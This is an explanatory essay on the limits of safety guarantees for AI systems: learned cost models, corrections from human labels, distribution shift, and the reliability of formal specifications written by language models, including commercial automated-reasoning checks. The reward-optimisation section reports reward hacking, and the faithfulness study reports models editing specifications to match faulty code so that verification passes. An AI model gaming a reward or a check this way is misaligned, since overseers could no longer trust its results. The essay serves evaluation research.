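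It's also unclear what a cost of zero means. The training objective depends only on the difference between the costs of two replies, so adding 10 to every cost would leave it unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't determine which cost separates harmless replies from harmful ones. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, had extra terms in its objective that pushed the costs of harmful replies up and those of harmless replies down. Chittepu and colleagues left out these terms.

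Two further assumptions are that the average cost is normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large sample, and that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

In 30 runs with δ set to 10%, the method never returned an unsafe model. By the rule of three, this is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%, so it only just supports the claimed limit. "Unsafe" here meant exceeding the threshold on the same learned cost, so the experiment tested the statistics and couldn't have exposed a mistake in the cost model. In a separate comparison on 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated the new method's reply less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46 times and more harmful 29 times. This is some independent evidence of improvement, but it comes from another network and doesn't show how often either model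 causes harm.

### Correcting the labels with a human sample

If people can label some of the replies, their labels can correct the network's. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proved that this gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about the network. Suppose the network labels *N* replies, and both people and the network label another *n*. Let *g* be the network's label, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and *z* the human label. The estimated rate of harm is

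(average of *g* over the *N* replies) + (average of *z* − *g* over the *n* replies)

The second term measures the network's bias and removes it.

For example, suppose the network labels 2% of 100,000 replies harmful. People then check another 1,000 replies and find 30 harmful ones, of which the network caught 20, with no false alarms. The network therefore missed 10 in 1,000, or 1%, and adding this to the 2% gives an estimate of 3%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. The 1,000 human labels alone would also give an estimate of 3%, but with a margin of about 1.1 points. Using the network's labels narrows the margin as much as nearly 1,900 extra human labels would, even though the network misses a third of the harmful replies.

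A less accurate network can make the estimate less precise than using no network at all, because its disagreements with people add noise to the correction. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying *g* by a number λ in both terms. Setting λ to zero removes the network from the formula, and setting it to one gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable choice makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone.

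If people labelled some of the model's replies, prediction-powered inference would turn Chittepu and colleagues' test into a test of harm as people judge it. But rare harms would still require a very large number of labels. If the network overlooks a type of harm that occurs in one reply in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 human labels will almost certainly contain no example of it, so the correction for it will be zero. To be 95% confident that the network overlooks harm in fewer than one reply in a million, people would still have to check about three million replies and find no overlooked harm.

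### When the controller changes the data

All these guarantees depend on the system meeting the same mix of situations in use as in testing, but the system's own decisions affect that mix. Suppose a robot's network failed to detect a person in 0.1% of test images, all of them from one dim aisle. The robot rarely stops there, so a planner would tend to choose that aisle. If those images become 100 times as common as they were in the test, the error rate rises to 10%, although the network hasn't changed.

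In general, let P₀ be the distribution of situations in the test and P₁ the distribution under the new controller. The density ratio w(x) = P₁(x)/P₀(x) is the factor by which situation *x* has become more common. Then

error rate under P₁ = E₀[w(x) · 1{error at x}] ≤ β · (error rate under P₀)

where E₀ is the average over the test distribution, 1{error at x} is 1 if the network is wrong at *x* and 0 otherwise, and β is the largest value of *w*. With β = 100 and a measured rate of 0.1%, the bound is 10%. The robot reaches this only if its extra visits fall exactly on the errors, as they do in the aisle. If the new controller reaches situations that the test never included, β is infinite and the test gives no bound.

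People also react to the robot. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) uses the term "endogenous distribution shift" for a shift caused by changes to the controller itself. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) measured one in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, using a simulation of a car passing a pedestrian. The pedestrian moved away from the car, but the car's predictor was designed to ignore this reaction. Conformal prediction should have produced regions that contained the pedestrian in 90% of runs. With only one calibration, that share fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating after each change of plan also failed at first, because each calibration reflected the pedestrian's reaction to the previous plan.

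The effect is sometimes smaller. In a second simulation, a small drone flew among five others and avoided all collisions with every calibration method. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so a change in the first drone's plan made little difference to them.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which a calibrated safety filter itself causes the failure. The state is a single number *x*, which starts between 0 and 1 and is safe while it is at least zero. The model is ẋ = u, but the true dynamics are ẋ = −(1 + x)u, so a positive action lowers *x*. During calibration, the controller always uses *u* = −0.3, which raises *x* and keeps every run safe. The model's error stays below 1.34 in 90% of these two-second runs.

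The engineers now use this error as the margin in a barrier-function filter. With the wrong model, the filter requires *u* to be at least 1.34 − 0.5*x*. This bound is positive at every starting point, so *x* falls, and every run leaves the safe set within two seconds. The model's error also exceeds 1.34 on every run, because the error grows with the size of the action and the filter requires much larger actions than those used in calibration.

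### Optimising a learned reward

Training a language model to maximise a learned reward creates the same problem. Imagine a chatbot that can give 10,000 replies, all equally common in the test data. The learned reward scores 9,999 of them correctly, and the best of these is worth 1. The last reply is worth 0, but the learned reward gives it a score of 2. The average error is only 0.0002, but a chatbot that maximises the learned reward gives the worthless reply every time.

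In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2024) measure the damage by regret, the true reward that the trained system loses compared with the best possible one. For a given data distribution that covers all behaviour, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. In the example, no single error can be more than 10,000 times the average, and the regret can't be more than twice the largest error, so guaranteeing regret below 0.1 would require an average error below five in a million. However, Fluri and colleagues proved that for any fixed error rate there are realistic data distributions under which regret is high. They found similar failures even when training penalises the system for departing from its original behaviour, which is common practice with language models.

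*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more favourable result for a different penalty. It assumes that the learned reward is correlated with the true one in the situations the original system visits. Training then provably improves the true reward if it penalises the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of (w(x) − 1)² over those situations. A standard inequality shows why this helps. If the original error rate is *p*, the new rate is at most

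p + √(χ² · p(1 − p))

In the aisle example, *p* is 0.001 and χ² is about 9.8, so the bound is 10%, exactly the rate the robot reached. If the penalty keeps χ² below 1, the bound is 3.3%. This is still 33 times the measured rate, so even a small permitted shift can greatly increase the error rate when errors are rare. In the paper's experiments, penalising changes in the situations visited gave better true rewards than the usual penalty on changes in the actions chosen.

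Other work updates the reward as the system changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to training examples that the current system is more likely to produce. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) collects new human feedback to correct a flawed reward and proves bounds on regret for rewards that are linear in a set of features.

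Better coverage doesn't help if the labels measure the wrong thing, though. In a small example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), people compare states partly by what they lead to, as well as by their own worth. One state has a true reward of −1 but leads to a valuable state. Its learned reward is too high, so the trained system stays there forever and earns −1 per step. With one choice of the example's parameters, the best policy earns 8.25. The trained system fails in this way even though the comparisons connect every state and the learned reward fits them as well as possible.

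### Calibrating under shift

Several methods adjust a calibration for changes in the data, and each replaces exchangeability with another assumption. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that some of these methods give guarantees that hold for each new controller, while others give guarantees that hold only in the long run.

| Method | What it must assume | What it guarantees |
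|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe it | The density ratio is known, and the same input still has the same distribution of correct answers | Target coverage, on average |
| Giving older data less weight | A limit on how far the data have drifted, which nobody knows exactly | Target coverage minus a term that grows with the drift |
| Adjusting the bound during operation | The system learns the correct answer after its predictions | Target coverage as a long-run average |
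| Iterative updates, by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | A safe starting point, new test runs for each controller, and a limit on how strongly the surroundings react | Target coverage for each new controller, with a chosen confidence |
| Conformal policy control, by Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) | A safe starting policy, computable action probabilities, and a stable mix of contexts | Average risk close to the target |

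For the warehouse robot, weighting would require engineers to estimate the density ratio between two distributions of camera images. Adjusting the bound during operation requires the robot to learn where people really were. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, identifies the lack of such ground truth as the main limit on monitoring systems in use. A long-run average also allows failures to cluster, so a robot with 99% coverage over 100 days could be wrong for one entire day.

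Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate how far a change in the car's plan could move the pedestrian, and add that distance to the calibrated bound before the car uses the new plan. In their simulation, this kept coverage at the 90% target while the car's plans became more efficient. The calculation needs a constant that bounds how much the pedestrian reacts to a given change. Engineers can work out this constant from the equations of a simulation, but they would have to estimate it for real people, and it may not be small, as with the robot near a kerb.

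In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues limit the density ratio directly. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action. The method caps the probability an optimised policy gives each action at β times its probability under a policy known to be safe. It starts with a very low β and raises it while a cautious estimate of the risk, calculated from the safe policy's data, stays within the user's limit. This suits language models because a developer can compute the probability of any output, though not how the world will respond to it. The guarantee holds for exact weights, but these take too much computation, so the implementation approximates them.

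The method was tested on a small language model that designed sequences for a synthetic test resembling protein engineering. The share of infeasible designs soon rose above 80% without the method but stayed near the chosen limit with it. Performance improved most when that limit was above 60%. A limit that high is acceptable when a failure wastes one evaluation, but not when it injures someone. With a strict limit, β has to stay low, and the system can do little that the safe policy didn't already do.

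## How often do language models write the wrong specification?

A language model can also write the specification as a formula that people can read, like the lane-keeping barrier functions described earlier. Researchers can test such a formula on cases with known answers and count how often a model's specification gets one wrong. Three studies from 2026 did this for short programs, whose requirements are much easier to state exactly than "never strike a person".

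### Tests from programming contests

On the website Codeforces, competitors write programs to solve short, precisely worded problems. Once a program has passed the official tests, rivals may try to "hack" it with an input designed to break it. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) turned 581 of these problems into a benchmark called Verus-SpecBench. A model reads the problem in English and writes a specification for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The specification's precondition states which inputs the program must handle, and its postcondition states which outputs are correct for each input.

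The benchmark checks each specification against an average of 234 test cases from the official tests and the hacks. The specification must accept every valid input and correct output, and reject every invalid input and incorrect output. Verus first tries to prove whether the specification accepts or rejects a case. If that fails, the benchmark compiles the specification into an ordinary program and runs it on the case, so nobody has to write a reference specification. The models could run Verus and try three sample cases, with a limit of 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem.

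| Model | Passed every test | Accepted every valid input and correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Three open models | 21.5% to 25.5% | 24.8% to 31.8% |

For 76.6% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that accepted everything it should, but about a quarter of those specifications also accepted something they should have rejected. The model had usually understood the problem even when its specification was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues had its Python solutions to 187 of these problems, and 153 were correct.

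GPT-5.3-Codex also solved different problems on different attempts. In each of three runs over the whole benchmark, it solved 56% to 58% of the problems. It solved 75.6% at least once, but only 34.8% all three times.

Three kinds of error recurred in the wrong specifications. Some omitted a property that the problem guarantees about its input. For example, one problem gives a set of rectangles, guarantees that all but one of them share a point, and asks the program to find that point. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both checked that the coordinates were in range but omitted the guarantee that the rectangles share a point.

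Other specifications accepted incorrect outputs. In one problem, the program must group a range of whole numbers into pairs whose two numbers share no factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that each pair contain an odd number, so it accepted the pair 3 and 6.

Finally, some specifications rejected correct outputs. For a problem about counting the grid points inside a set of circles, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a complicated formula that rejected correct answers. Opus 4.6 succeeded with a simpler formula that counts the points column by column.

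As in the sorting example, the dangerous error is accepting incorrect outputs. If a specification rejects correct outputs, the proof usually fails. A missing guarantee about the input only makes the proof harder, because the program has to work on more inputs than necessary. The failure rates in the table therefore overstate how often a model would have led a verifier to approve bad code. Many of the open models' failures were specifications that didn't compile.

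An overly strict precondition is a less obvious danger, because a verifier checks only the inputs that the precondition allows. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) constructed a specification whose precondition excluded every input the program was meant to handle, yet it got a perfect score on tests of the postcondition. Any program satisfies such a specification on the excluded inputs, because the specification sets no requirements for them. Verus-SpecBench would catch this error because it also tests whether the precondition accepts valid inputs.

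The tests can't find every mistake, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, so some specifications that passed may also be wrong. The requirements in contest problems are also unusually precise, and a model that leaves out a condition written in the problem is unlikely to do better when a customer never wrote the condition down.

### When the proof fails instead of the specification

The second study produced much lower scores, partly because it required much more proof. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues gave models the descriptions and correct Python code of 164 short programming tasks and had them write specifications for Rocq, a proof assistant that engineers have used to verify compilers. They call their evaluation method COINS.

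A specification first has to compile. A language model then tries to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts the correct output for each of the task's test inputs (about 756 per task). Rocq checks these proofs, so a successful one is reliable evidence. If an attempt fails, either the specification is wrong or the model couldn't find the proof. The last test uses ten incorrect outputs, and the specification fails if the model can prove that it accepts any of them.

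Scores ranged from 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.05% (46 of the 164 tasks) for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Yang and colleagues also wrote a specification for each task by hand, over several person-weeks, and had experts review them. Gemini, the best prover they tried, could complete the proofs for the correct outputs for only 50 of these specifications (30.49%), so by this measure its own specifications were almost as good as the hand-written ones.

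Requiring so many proofs makes a low score likely even for a good specification. If a prover succeeded on each case independently 99.8% of the time, it would complete all 756 only 22% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since the model reuses its first proof as a pattern, but the drop was similarly steep. Gemini proved the first case for 124 of the human-written specifications and all the cases for 50. The 30.49% isn't a strict ceiling, because some correct specifications are easier to reason about than others, and the six models together had passing specifications for 59 tasks.

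None of the 107 model-written specifications that passed the tests of correct outputs was then found to accept an incorrect one. Yang and colleagues conclude that specifications which pass enough tests are usually precise. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Gemini attempted a proof only if it first judged that the specification accepted the incorrect output. A weak specification therefore passed if Gemini wrongly judged that it rejected the output. Verus-SpecBench, which could run specifications directly, found more than a hundred by GPT-5.3-Codex alone that accepted everything they should but also something they shouldn't.

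Many of the failures in COINS were harmless because they would have blocked a proof. The three strongest models produced 156 specifications that didn't compile, most often because they mixed up types that Rocq keeps separate, such as natural numbers and integers. Rocq reports such errors immediately. Claude 4.5 Opus also wrote a specification that compiled but contradicted itself. The program had to return the first of the longest strings in a list. When the list contained the same string twice, the specification required position 1 to come no later than position 0, which no program can satisfy.

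Nair and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 350 tasks in Lean. When they simply prompted the model, about 85% of its specifications passed Lean's type checker, which rejects malformed formulas but not wrong ones. They also tried to test how the specifications behaved on 189 of the tasks, using four set-ups. Of the 469 attempts that didn't pass, 357 involved errors in the evaluation software, so the experiment can't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol's specifications were faithful.

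They also found a mistake in one of the benchmark's own reference specifications. It should define the area of a triangle, but because of a misplaced condition, it constrains the answer only when the base is zero. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, it accepts an area of 999. If a model wrote the correct formula, its specification would not match this reference.

### Copying the program's mistake

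Agarwal and colleagues gave their models only the problem, and Yang and colleagues gave theirs code known to be correct. In practice, a developer may ask for a specification of existing code that may contain a mistake. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied this situation with 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 contest problems. Of the programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. The models received the problem and the program but were not told whether the program was correct.

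A faithful specification should make verification succeed for a correct program and fail for a faulty one. The danger is that the model takes the specification from the program instead of the problem. One published example concerns a diamond built from square cells. A diamond of order 1 is a single cell, and each later order adds every cell that shares a side with the one before. The program returns the number of cells, which it computes as 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the program, GPT-5.5 wrote this specification, shown here in full:

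```
requires 0 <= n <= 32768;
assigns \nothing;
ensures \result == 2*n*(n-1)+1;
```

The first line is the precondition, the second states that the function changes nothing else in memory, and the third is the postcondition. The formula is correct, but GPT-5.5 took it directly from the code. The input range also matches the code better than the problem. It allows *n* up to 32,768, the largest value for which the answer fits in a 32-bit integer, whereas the specification GPT-5.5 wrote when it could see the problem stops at 100.

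Suppose the programmer had typed 2n(n + 1) + 1, which gives five cells for order 1 instead of one. A model that copied the formula would copy the mistake, and the verifier would only confirm that the program matches its own formula. Given the problem as well as the program, GPT-5.5 defined the count step by step, as the problem does. That specification would have exposed the mistake, but the verifier couldn't prove that the step-by-step definition agrees with the correct formula, so the correct program failed verification.

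A specification that copies an error from the program is worse for safety than one that is merely weak. Verification can't reveal a mistake that the program and specification share, as with the two stop-sign networks, and the program will fail verification once someone fixes the mistake. A weak specification misses some errors, but it may catch others, and the corrected program still passes.

For example, the warehouse robot needed 3.2 metres to avoid a person walking towards it. Suppose its program mistakenly starts braking at 2.5 metres, and a model derives its specification from that code: "brake exactly when the distance is 2.5 metres or less". The program passes verification even though the robot can hit someone. If an engineer then corrects the program to brake at 3.5 metres, verification fails, and the correction looks like a bug.

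Wang and colleagues measured how often the models made such mistakes. The first row of the table covers the correct programs, and the other rows cover the 903 faulty ones.

| Outcome | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that passed verification, of 500 | 126 | 73 | 78 |
| Well-formed specifications for faulty programs, of 903 | 727 | 490 | 513 |
| Faithful | 235 | 222 | 219 |
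| Unfaithful, though the faulty program still failed | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Faulty program passed because the specification copied its error | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Faulty program passed because the specification was too weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Unclassified | 303 | 82 | 116 |

For each model, only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs received a faithful specification. GPT-5.5's specifications let only 33 of the faulty programs (3.7%) pass, but correct programs seldom passed either. If half of all programs were faulty, about one in eight programs that passed with GPT-5.5's specifications would be faulty, and nearly two in five with GPT-5.4-mini's. On a subset of the programs, GPT-5.5 did better by reasoning about the code in ordinary language. It accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the faulty ones, so under the same assumption about one in fifteen accepted programs would be faulty.

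The rate of false passes also depends on program complexity. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 31 of 48 correct programs without branches or loops passed, as did 9 of 72 faulty ones. Among programs with nested loops, only 5 of 172 correct ones passed, and no faulty ones did. If provers improve enough to handle complex programs, more of the copied errors in them could pass too.

The classifications are less certain than the counts of what passed. Wang and colleagues ran each specification on up to 40 test inputs and classified it by which of the program's runs it rejected. They left 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications unclassified, often because they were too complex for the tools. In a sample of 50, people judged 15 faithful, whereas the automatic method found only 7, so the estimate of a quarter may be too low for this model. But the method can also count a specification as faithful even if it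 accepts more than half of the program's wrong answers.

The division of the 33 false passes into 27 misled specifications and 6 weak ones is also uncertain. As printed, the rule classifies a specification as misled by the program if it rejects enough of the program's runs. But a specification that exactly copied the program's behaviour would reject none of them, so the rule would classify it as weak. The people who read the sample still found more misled specifications (19) than weak ones (6).

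Feedback from the verifier helped mainly when the program was correct. Wang and colleagues had the models first work out the requirements from the problem alone, then write a specification and revise it after each verification attempt. With GPT-5.5, the number of correct programs that passed rose from 126 to 166. For faulty programs, GPT-5.5 wrote 256 faithful specifications without the revisions and 251 with them. A failed verification doesn't show whether the program or the specification is wrong, and a model can remove the failure by changing a faithful specification to match a faulty program.

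Wang and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. The same models might do better with it on. All three studies also tested models that are no longer the newest, so their error rates may not apply to current ones.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Companies already sell checks that depend on this kind of translation. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. According to AWS, the customer uploads the policy, and an automated process divides it into small units, translates them into logic and combines the results. The customer can then review and edit the rules and variables. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into the same logic, and a solver checks whether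 the answer agrees with the rules.

In AWS's example, a customer who wants to correct the spelling of a name on a ticket must send an email within 24 hours of buying it. A faithful translation could be

allowed → (by email ∧ hours since purchase ≤ 24)

Suppose the translation of the rule leaves out "by email". If the chatbot then tells someone to telephone within three hours, the solver will find no conflict with the rules, because it is reasoning correctly from a wrong formula. The same thing happens if the translation of the rule is right but the translation of the answer leaves out the telephone.

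AWS's advertising doesn't always make this condition clear. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate, but also described the product more narrowly, as verifying compliance with policies that experts have created. Elsewhere, AWS states that every verdict comes with a proof the customer can inspect. The solver can prove its verdict on the formulas even if the chatbot's answer is false.

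AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), which announces the product's general availability, advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". It doesn't define accuracy or describe a test set, and "up to" suggests a best case. The figure could mean the share of correct answers that the check approves, the share of approved answers that are correct, or the share of all verdicts that are right.

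The meaning of the advertised figure depends on which of these AWS measured, and on what answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 9,900 are correct. A check that approved everything would score 100% by the first definition and 99% by the other two, but it would catch none of the 100 wrong answers. The customer needs to know how many wrong answers the check would approve, and that can't be worked out from the advertised figure.

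The same announcement promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the rules. The guarantee applies once the policy and the answer are in logical form. A sound solver makes no mistakes in its deductions, so the 99% accuracy figure must cover more than those deductions. It presumably covers the whole process, including translation errors and perhaps answers for which the solver reached no verdict.

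*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a paper with several AWS co-authors, calls the guarantee from such systems "powerful but conditional", because the solver certifies only what follows from the translation it receives. A wrong translation can easily produce the expected verdict. For example, if a model writes x < 5 instead of x > 5, a solver that looks for a possible value of *x* will find one either way.

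The test set contained 950 of language models' translations of 197 problems. Of these translations, 260 (27%) gave the expected verdict but weren't logically equivalent to the reference translation, though some may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous problem. The paper doesn't test Amazon's product, so 27% isn't the product's error rate. Amazon's customers can also correct the translated policy before they use it. But this review happens before the chatbot answers anything, so it can't cover the translation of the answers.

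## Can a generated specification be checked when no correct one exists to compare it with?

Researchers could count the errors described above because contest problems come with tests and some benchmarks come with reference specifications. A customer with a new requirement usually has neither. Proving that a specification is correct would require a precise statement of what the customer wanted. That statement would be another specification, and the same doubt would apply to it.

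Proof alone can't show that a specification is correct, because at some point a person has to compare a formal text with an intention that nobody has written formally. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, concludes that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct. Even a benchmark's official specification can be wrong. Nair and colleagues found one for a triangle problem that accepted an area of 999. The available checks can detect signs of error, but each misses some kinds of error.

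### Specifications that are too easy to satisfy

A vacuity check looks for a specification that holds for a reason unrelated to its purpose. It doesn't require knowing what the author wanted. A tool can check, for example, whether the precondition allows any input at all, or whether the "if" part of a rule can ever be true. The rule "if the flag is up, stop" fails this check when the robot's flag can never go up. Amster and colleagues describe a related step in a system called AlphaVerus, where a model tries to write a trivial program that meets the specification. A program that always returns an empty list would expose the weak sorting specification this way.

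These checks can't detect a specification that is nontrivial but wrong. A rule that makes the robot brake at 2.5 metres when it should brake at 3.5 would pass, because its condition occurs and no trivial program satisfies it.

### Tests, mutants and hacks

Correct outputs alone can't expose a weak specification, so engineers also need incorrect outputs that the specification should reject. Lahiri describes creating these by altering correct outputs, which can be done before anyone has written a program. Other researchers run mutants, which are copies of a correct program with a deliberate bug, and collect the wrong outputs.

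The result depends on which wrong outputs the engineers try. For the input 3, 1, 2, the weak sorting specification rejects the output 3, 1, 2 because it isn't in increasing order. If the engineers only shuffled the items, this specification would look strong. They would find the problem only if they tried an output that is in increasing order but has a missing, extra or changed item.

People who are trying to break a program produce more realistic cases. In the benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, most of the evidence of weak specifications comes from Codeforces hacks, since the official tests contain only valid inputs and correct outputs. A hack whose input Codeforces rejected tests the precondition, and a wrong answer from the attacked program tests the postcondition. Agarwal and colleagues found that additional tests increasingly repeated failures already seen. This suggests that more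 cases of the same kind would add little, but it doesn't rule out errors that no competitor's program made. A company with a new requirement also has no existing hacks to test its specification with.

Tests are more useful for repairing a specification if each one is linked to a particular requirement. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriSpecGen, a system that links them this way. A model first splits the description into small requirements. If the task is to find the most frequent item in a list, the requirements are that the list isn't empty, that no other item occurs more often than the one returned, and that ties are broken by a given rule. The model writes tests for each requirement, then a specification in Lean with a clause for each. If the specification accepts the wrong item when there is a tie, the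 system traces the failure to the tie-breaking requirement and prompts the model to repair that clause. Once all the tests pass, the model tries to write new ones that break the specification.

The table shows the percentage of the 189 Lean tasks in the VERINA benchmark for which the specification passed VERINA's own tests. VeriSpecGen never had access to those tests.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
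|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| Revision guided by the model's own judgement | 72.2% | 27.0% |
| Revision guided by tests, without separate requirements | 73.8% | 20.9% |
| VeriSpecGen without the final attempts to break the specification | 81.0% | 48.9% |
| VeriSpecGen | 86.6% | 50.3% |

The weaker model did worse with feedback from its own judgement or from tests alone than with no feedback, but much better when the system's feedback identified which requirement had failed.

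The list of requirements is still a model's reading of the description. If the model overlooks a requirement, no clause enforces it and probably no test covers it. In this experiment, a model-written program also supplied the outputs treated as correct. Ye and colleagues take no part of the specification from the program's code, so the model can't copy a wrong formula from that code. But if the program gives wrong outputs, the tests will push the specification towards accepting them.

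### Comparing separate attempts

Another option is to have a model write the specification many times and choose the most common version, using a solver to check whether differently written formulas mean the same thing. This works if the mistakes differ between attempts, but models often repeat the same one.

A vote among generated specifications can choose a wrong one. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to find the last position in a list where an item is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. In 30 attempts, the model Qwen3.6-Flash wrote a correct specification five times, but eight times it wrote the same wrong one, which accepts −1 for every list.

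Dai and colleagues try to make the model approach the task in two different ways. Their program cuts the model's first attempts into fragments and uses these as the vocabulary of two small formal languages. It chooses the cuts so that the same formula has a different structure in each language. The model then writes the specification again in both languages, and the method accepts it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent.

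With the best of three model set-ups, 81% of the specifications the new method accepted for short Python tasks passed the researchers' tests, compared with 70% for voting. For contest problems, the figures were 69% and 61%. Across the three set-ups, the new method accepted a specification for 30% of the Python tasks, while voting accepted one for 73%. But the models' initial attempts included a correct specification for only 39% of these tasks, so voting must have accepted wrong ones for at least a third of them.

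Using both languages reduced shared mistakes only a little. For the Python tasks, two wrong specifications were equivalent 25% of the time when they were in the same language and 22% of the time when they were in different languages. For the contest problems, the rates were 10% and 6%.

A second formalisation can also be produced without a language model. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses fixed rules to turn a separate linguistic analysis of the sentence into logic, then compares the resulting readings with the model's formula. If the comparison is inconclusive, the system abstains. The rule-based readings are less likely to repeat the model's errors, but they are based only on the sentence, so the comparison can't detect a condition that the customer forgot to write.

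### Translating the formula back into English

Most customers can't read a formal specification, but they can read an English description of it. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses such a description in an automatic check. A model translates a rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

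The test used 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. At first, the formulas agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the type of law. After a model identified and repaired the faulty step, agreement rose to between 79% and 95%. A separate, smaller network then compared each original rule with its English reconstruction. It flagged a change in meaning in about 16% of the cases where the formulas agreed and 29% of those where they didn't. Although that network also makes mistakes, agreement is clearly some evidence of faithfulness, but far from proof.

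The check can't find an omission in the first translation if the later steps preserve it. If the first formula for the ticket rule in AWS's example leaves out "by email", the English made from that formula will leave it out too, and so will the second formula. The solver will then report that the two formulas agree. Dai and colleagues also tested round trips. Even with their best set-up, only 43% of the specifications that passed for contest problems were correct.

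#### claimcheck

Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, uses two models to check a formal specification against the English requirement. One model describes the specification in English without seeing the requirement. The other compares that description with the requirement and decides whether they mean the same thing. The missing email condition would show up in this comparison.

The translator does not see the requirement, which is meant to keep the requirement from influencing its description of the formula. In one example, the requirement is to remove the first element of an array, but the specification removes the last. The translator described the result as all elements except the last one, and the judge flagged that the wrong element was missing. When Amster and colleagues let the translator see the requirement, claimcheck's detection rate for faulty specifications fell by 6 to 9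 percentage points.

Amster and colleagues' benchmark has 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text: 362 in Dafny, 1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle (another proof assistant) and 656 in Rocq. The Dafny pairs come from textbook programs and the others from a mathematics competition. The faulty pairs contain deliberate errors. In about a third of all pairs, they rewrote a faithful formal text without changing its meaning, so a judge can't score well just by detecting edits.

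Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that the method confirms and the percentage of faulty pairs that it disputes. Guessing would score 50. The "informed" single call receives the same list of harmless rewrites and common errors as claimcheck's judge.

| Method, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call that sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
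| Informed single call | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, with a judge that also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

claimcheck gains 4.2 to 6.0 points over the informed call, mostly because it raises fewer false alarms. For safety, missed faults matter more, and here the results are mixed. On Dafny, the share of faulty pairs that the method disputes rose from 92.3% to 94.5%. On Lean, it fell from 95.9% to 88.4%, so claimcheck missed nearly three times as many faults as the informed call. On Isabelle and Rocq, it fell by at most 3.3 points. The drop on Lean may be larger because, of the three sets of competition problems, only the Lean one includes small changes to numbers and inequalities, which an English description can blur.

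A stronger judge may make the extra step unnecessary. Amster and colleagues tried other judges only in the variant where the judge also sees the formal text. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, this variant scored within one point of the informed single call in every language, and sometimes below it. Gemini's single call scored 95.6 on Dafny, higher than claimcheck with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nobody has reported whether hiding the formal text from the strongest judge would help.

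### How many faulty specifications get through

Suppose a model writes 1,000 Dafny specifications and 200 are faulty. Because claimcheck disputes 94.5% of faulty specifications, it would catch 189 and confirm 11. It confirms 91.7% of faithful ones, so it would confirm about 734 of the other 800 and dispute about 66. About 1.5% of the specifications it confirms would therefore be faulty (11 of 745), and about a quarter of its warnings would be false alarms.

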